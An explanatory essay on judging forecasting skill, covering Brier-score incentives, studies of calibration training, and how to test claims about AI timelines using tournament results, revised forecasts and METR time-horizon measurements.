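Suppose 100 people compete for a prize by forecasting ten unrelated events, and all of them know that each event has a 70% chance of happening. Ninety-nine answer 70% every time, and one answers 100%. Her expected Brier score is 0.30, much worse than the others' 0.21. But she wins outright if all ten events happen, because she scores 0 and they score 0.09, or if nine happen, because she scores 0.10 and they score 0.13. The chance of one or the other is 15%. If she answered honestly, she would tie with everyone else and could expect a hundredth of the prize.

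The winner of a large contest may therefore be someone who exaggerated and got lucky. An assessor should check how often the winner's most confident forecasts came true, and how she did in other seasons. Organisers can avoid the problem by tying each person's reward to her own score. In an experiment described below, from *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), each participant could win a $4 bonus, with a probability of 1 minus her Brier score. Honest answers gave her the best chance of the bonus, whatever the others did.

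### Does calibration feedback work?

A forecaster may find that her 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time. Psychologists have tested whether showing people such figures helps them improve. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each. After every session, participants saw graphs of their calibration and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

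Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, found a similar jump with real forecasts. Their participants predicted football games in four sessions of 55 forecasts. Calibration feedback improved calibration in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Learning only the results had very little effect, and feedback about resolution was not much better.

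Improving resolution seems to require a different kind of help. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, some students went through their calibration graphs with an experimenter, some heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest had no training. All the students then judged 100 new slides. The table shows averages before and after.

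| Group | Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | Resolution, hard slides | Hit rate, hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Art lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| No training | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |

The students who received calibration feedback lowered their confidence on all slides, including the easy ones, where they ended up slightly underconfident. They did not get better at telling the periods apart. The lecture did improve that ability, but it raised confidence as well, and on the easy slides confidence rose by more than accuracy. A forecaster who has just read up on a subject should therefore check her calibration again. (Stone and Opel promised $20 to each of the three most accurate students, which may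 have tempted some to exaggerate, but all three groups had the same temptation.)

Personal sessions take an instructor's time, so researchers have looked for methods that take less of it. Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, tested automated individual feedback on people predicting baseball games. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the harder version of their training app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. The researchers compared statistically matched students, which is weaker evidence than random assignment, and they call the study exploratory.

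*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, two experiments with 610 and 871 people. They tested feedback using the "practical" score, a version of the log score introduced in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018). Its designers wanted a score that was easier to understand, and were willing to give up properness where it made a score harder to use. Participants picked the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence. One group saw the practical score after each answer and their overall over- or underconfidence after each block of questions. A second group learned only whether they were right, and a control group had no feedback. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

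The participants who saw their overconfidence after each block had much of the information that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants had, but no experimenter to explain it and suggest what to change, which may be why they did not improve. Other results don't fit a simple rule, however. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Onkal and Muradoglu, 1995), calibration improved in every feedback group, including people who learned only the outcomes. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that showing people their calibration brought their confidence closer to their accuracy than in a control group.

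Hegeman and colleagues tried a method with no personal feedback on calibration. They asked 300 novices to estimate the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Participants judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged 100 more and saw the prediction of an AI model that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the model's yes/no answer. Finally, all participants took a test without help.

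Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their miscalibration term in Murphy's formula fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups stayed at about 0.065. At the start, participants in all groups were right about 70% of the time, yet nearly half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The group that saw the cautious model's less extreme answers copied its general level of confidence without learning which cells deserved more confidence. Their resolution and hit rate did not improve statistically significantly more than those of the other groups. The same display might harm someone who was already too cautious. Participants took the test in the same session, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement lasts.

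To test her opinion of her rank, a forecaster has to write down the rank she expects before she starts, then compare her scores with other people's over a long, fixed set of questions. She can't infer her rank from better calibration. If everyone in a tournament takes the same training and improves equally, nobody's rank changes. A forecaster who learns to say 60% instead of 90% may become perfectly calibrated and still trail people who know more. Even feedback about rank may not help much when the tasks keep changing, as they did in Moore and Healy's quizzes.

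## How to test a claim to better judgment about AI timelines

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. People who publish timelines often cite special qualifications, such as an accurate record on political and economic questions, a detailed model of AI research they have built, or a job at an AI company. The milestones they care about most have not been reached, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. An assessor has to judge how much the resolved forecasts show about the unresolved ones.

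### What the forecaster is claiming

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six events that a timeline may refer to, from the first system with some particular ability to the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Even forecasts about ability alone use different milestones:

- The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team in the world without AI.
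- The same group predicts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.
- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

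The conditions attached to a forecast matter as much as its definitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050. But that date assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, the two figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and even odds only in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The two forecasts still conflict, because the AI Futures Project puts the more demanding system decades earlier.

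A reader also needs to know whether a forecast date is a mode, a median or some other summary figure. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over AI research during 2027, which was the team's modal, or single most likely, year. *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff as 2028, and other team members' medians as later in the 2020s or early 2030s. Kokotajlo later wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as proof that people had been planning around a fantasy. But the team had thought 2027 less likely than not from the start, so they don't deserve full blame if the takeover of AI research doesn't happen that year, or full credit if it does.

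### Forecasts that have resolved

The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

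| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

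Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every line. Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts about climate technology help explain how experts could do better than superforecasters on AI but no better overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts did so by more. A forecaster who tended to expect fast technical progress would have scored better on AI and worse on climate, even without special insight into either.

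### Who else answered

All the tournament's groups answered the same questions, so unequal difficulty does not distort the comparison. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' performance partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, and about slow-moving quantities, which kept to their trends.

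Who counts as an "expert" also needs checking. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also cite the tournament report, which found that 42% of experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The results may therefore not hold for AI researchers in general.

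Without a fixed set of questions, someone collecting AI forecasts can make forecasters look too bold or too timid by choosing which forecasts to include. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) covers what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, one had come true and four had failed, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would write 90% of code. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and only company leaders slightly faster. In a December 2024 survey, for example, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class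 mathematical problem around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### How many independent tests

The ratio in the last column of the table shows how strongly each result favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the results are independent, the ratios can be multiplied. For the three benchmarks, 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 is about 17. Someone who initially thought either group equally likely to have the more accurate view of AI progress would now be about 94% sure that the experts had it.

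But the benchmarks probably aren't independent, because companies were training larger and better language models, and a better model tends to improve on all of them. Suppose that all three results depended on a single burst of progress in language models, to which experts gave a 25% chance and superforecasters 8%. The first benchmark result would reveal the burst and favour the experts by about 3 to 1. The second and third would add no evidence, because anyone who knew about the burst would already expect them. The combined ratio would stay at 2 or 3, and the assessor should be 67–75% sure. The true ratio is probably between 3 and 17, and closer to 3 the more the benchmarks have in common. Including the Olympiad would raise the product to about 65, but that result also depended on better language models.

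Perfect records also become common when the answers to the questions depend on one another. Suppose 1,000 people with no skill guess the answers to five questions with even odds. If the questions are unrelated, about 31 people will get all five right. Now suppose that the pace of AI progress determines all five answers, and that half the people answer as if progress will be fast and the other half as if it will be slow. About 500 will have a perfect record, whether progress is fast or slow.

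Todd, for example, reports that he underestimated AI scores on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming problems. He had forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. He explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the slower and faster trends. Forecasters who guessed correctly that the faster trend would last would have beaten him on both tests because of that one guess.

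The panel's spring 2026 survey adds a more recent test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median, and the record could still pass the other two in the almost eight months that remained. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and wrote in late October that this seemed on track.

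Half of all medians should turn out too low, so one that does is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting. But if the year ends near 6 hours, the panel will have underestimated AI again. That would be a little more evidence against slow forecasts, though much less than a fresh test on an unrelated subject would provide.

### From next year's benchmarks to distant dates

Someone who passes these checks has shown skill at forecasting one to three years ahead, but the checks don't show whether that skill extends to events decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that long-range skill is hard to assess because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find early events that stand in for the distant ones.

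The tournament's accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run, although its organisers had hoped they would agree. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Across the whole group, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

The accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of views, so a reader could not have learned which risk estimate to believe by picking out the most accurate people. This does not show that short-range skill fails to carry over to long-range questions, because nobody knows yet whose long-range estimates are right. The organisers plan to test that directly by comparing accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The result also concerns the risk of catastrophe, so it offers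 little evidence about when AI will reach a given ability.

The closest evidence is Tetlock's study of forecasts over as much as 25 years, in which specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Neither subject resembles a technology that may speed up its own development. Evidence about AI systems that make forecasts is limited in a similar way. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds.

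One remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on early signs to look for. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Listing such questions in advance makes it harder to dismiss the evidence as irrelevant afterwards.

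### What a revised date reveals

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times and published the changes. The milestones differ, so the rows below do not form a single series.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI takes over AI research and speeds it up | Most likely year 2027; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
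| April 2026 | Same | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors think 2027 likely |

The April revision comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last two rows come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), whose forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

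The group also grades its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. By August the range was 70–90%. This resembles the defence of being wrong only on timing, but they measured the delay and used it to revise their dates. Still, they graded themselves, and the result depended on how they averaged. Averaging over individual predictions rather than categories would have given 75% in February, a figure they reported but trusted less. The scenario also underestimated revenue, giving the leading AI company $38 billion annualised in September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion.

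Forecasters should revise their probabilities when news arrives, but the size of their revisions can show whether they revise too much. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a milestone arrives before 2030. If her probabilities are sound, she cannot predict which way her forecast will move on average, because she should already have made any change she could foresee. The squares of all her changes, including the last jump to 0% or 100%, should then add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is her initial probability. Here that is 0.21, which is also her expected Brier score. If she goes from 30% to 60%, down to 20% and up to 70%, her squared changes already total 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.50. That may be bad luck on one question, but if it happens repeatedly, she either overreacts to news or starts with forecasts that are too confident.

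This calculation needs probabilities for one fixed event, which the table above doesn't give. The direction of the changes offers a weaker test. Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier in all three of his 2026 revisions, but if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Mowshowitz thinks many of November's revisions corrected earlier failures to update on evidence that had been available for months.

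The stated ranges are more informative. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of superintelligence were 2027 and 2195. That range is so wide that his later revisions of a year or two don't show he was overprecise about the date. His near-term forecasts look worse. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs.

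They had also become more confident just before the surprise. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better models and evidence had left them "somewhat more confident". Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of extrapolation, which he called independent, had given him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors conceded that they might unconsciously have picked inputs that suited their views. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate tests would be.

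Whether the surprise happened is disputed. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic had probably also given its researchers far more computing power for experiments, and that this may explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's work does. If he is right, the event the model rated below 4% may not have occurred. The forecast had a number and a date, but no agreed rule for deciding whether it had come true.

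Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The group also publishes probabilities for nearer events, such as who will control Khartoum before 2027, and anyone can score those within months. The three-year move is harder to judge. It looks like a normal response to news if Sentinel's earlier forecast gave 2028 a fair chance, but the earlier forecast was overprecise if it had all but ruled that year out.

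### General skill or knowledge of AI

One reason to trust general track records is that a superforecaster has been right about many unrelated subjects, which a single lucky opinion about AI can't explain. Superforecasters matched the specialists over 38 questions in the tournament, despite having no specialist training. People who study AI timelines for a living may have chosen the work because they already expected dramatic progress, and a detailed model can give them false confidence. Superforecasters also appear to have learned from their errors. By spring 2026, their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts', and they expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

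Those who prefer specialists can answer that general forecasting skill failed on the questions about AI. Superforecasters tend to expect little change, which works well on most questions but badly on a technology whose progress is speeding up. Specialists gave each AI result in the tournament two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. Specialists may also see results before the public does. METR, for example, based its November estimate on access inside Anthropic. A detailed model also shows its assumptions, so its makers can look for the faulty one when it fails.

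Employees of AI companies know more than outsiders about what AI can do, but they still seem to overestimate how much it speeds up their own work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if researchers really worked even 7 times faster, the company would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade for AI, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. Tadepalli says this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

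For questions about AI over the next year or two, the record slightly favours specialists, by roughly the 3 to 1 ratio worked out above. It doesn't show which group to favour on questions about 2040. Readers can also combine the two groups' forecasts rather than choose between them. In the tournament, the median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups.

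### What can be scored, and when

Readers can already test someone's claim to forecast benchmarks, revenue or time horizons better than others, provided that person gave probabilities in advance. Claims about the larger milestones can only be tested later, and some will be hard to settle even then.

| Forecast | Earliest full test | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Early 2027 | Depends on which models METR has measured |
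| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Start of 2028 | Depends on what a company would choose, which outsiders cannot observe |
| Top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | Start of 2028 | People may disagree about "virtually all tasks" |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 2030 | Rests on one person's judgment |
| A majority of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists | When they agree, or 2100 | May take decades |
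| Human extinction by 2100 | 2100 | Nobody could score a correct "yes" |

Some answers will also be stronger evidence than others. Superforecasters in the tournament gave the Bostrom question 1% and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1. The forecasts for 2028 are bolder, so a wrong one would count more against the person who made it. Suppose one person gives top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance of arriving before then and another gives it 5%. If it arrives, the result would favour the first by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the result would favour the second by 1.9 to 1.
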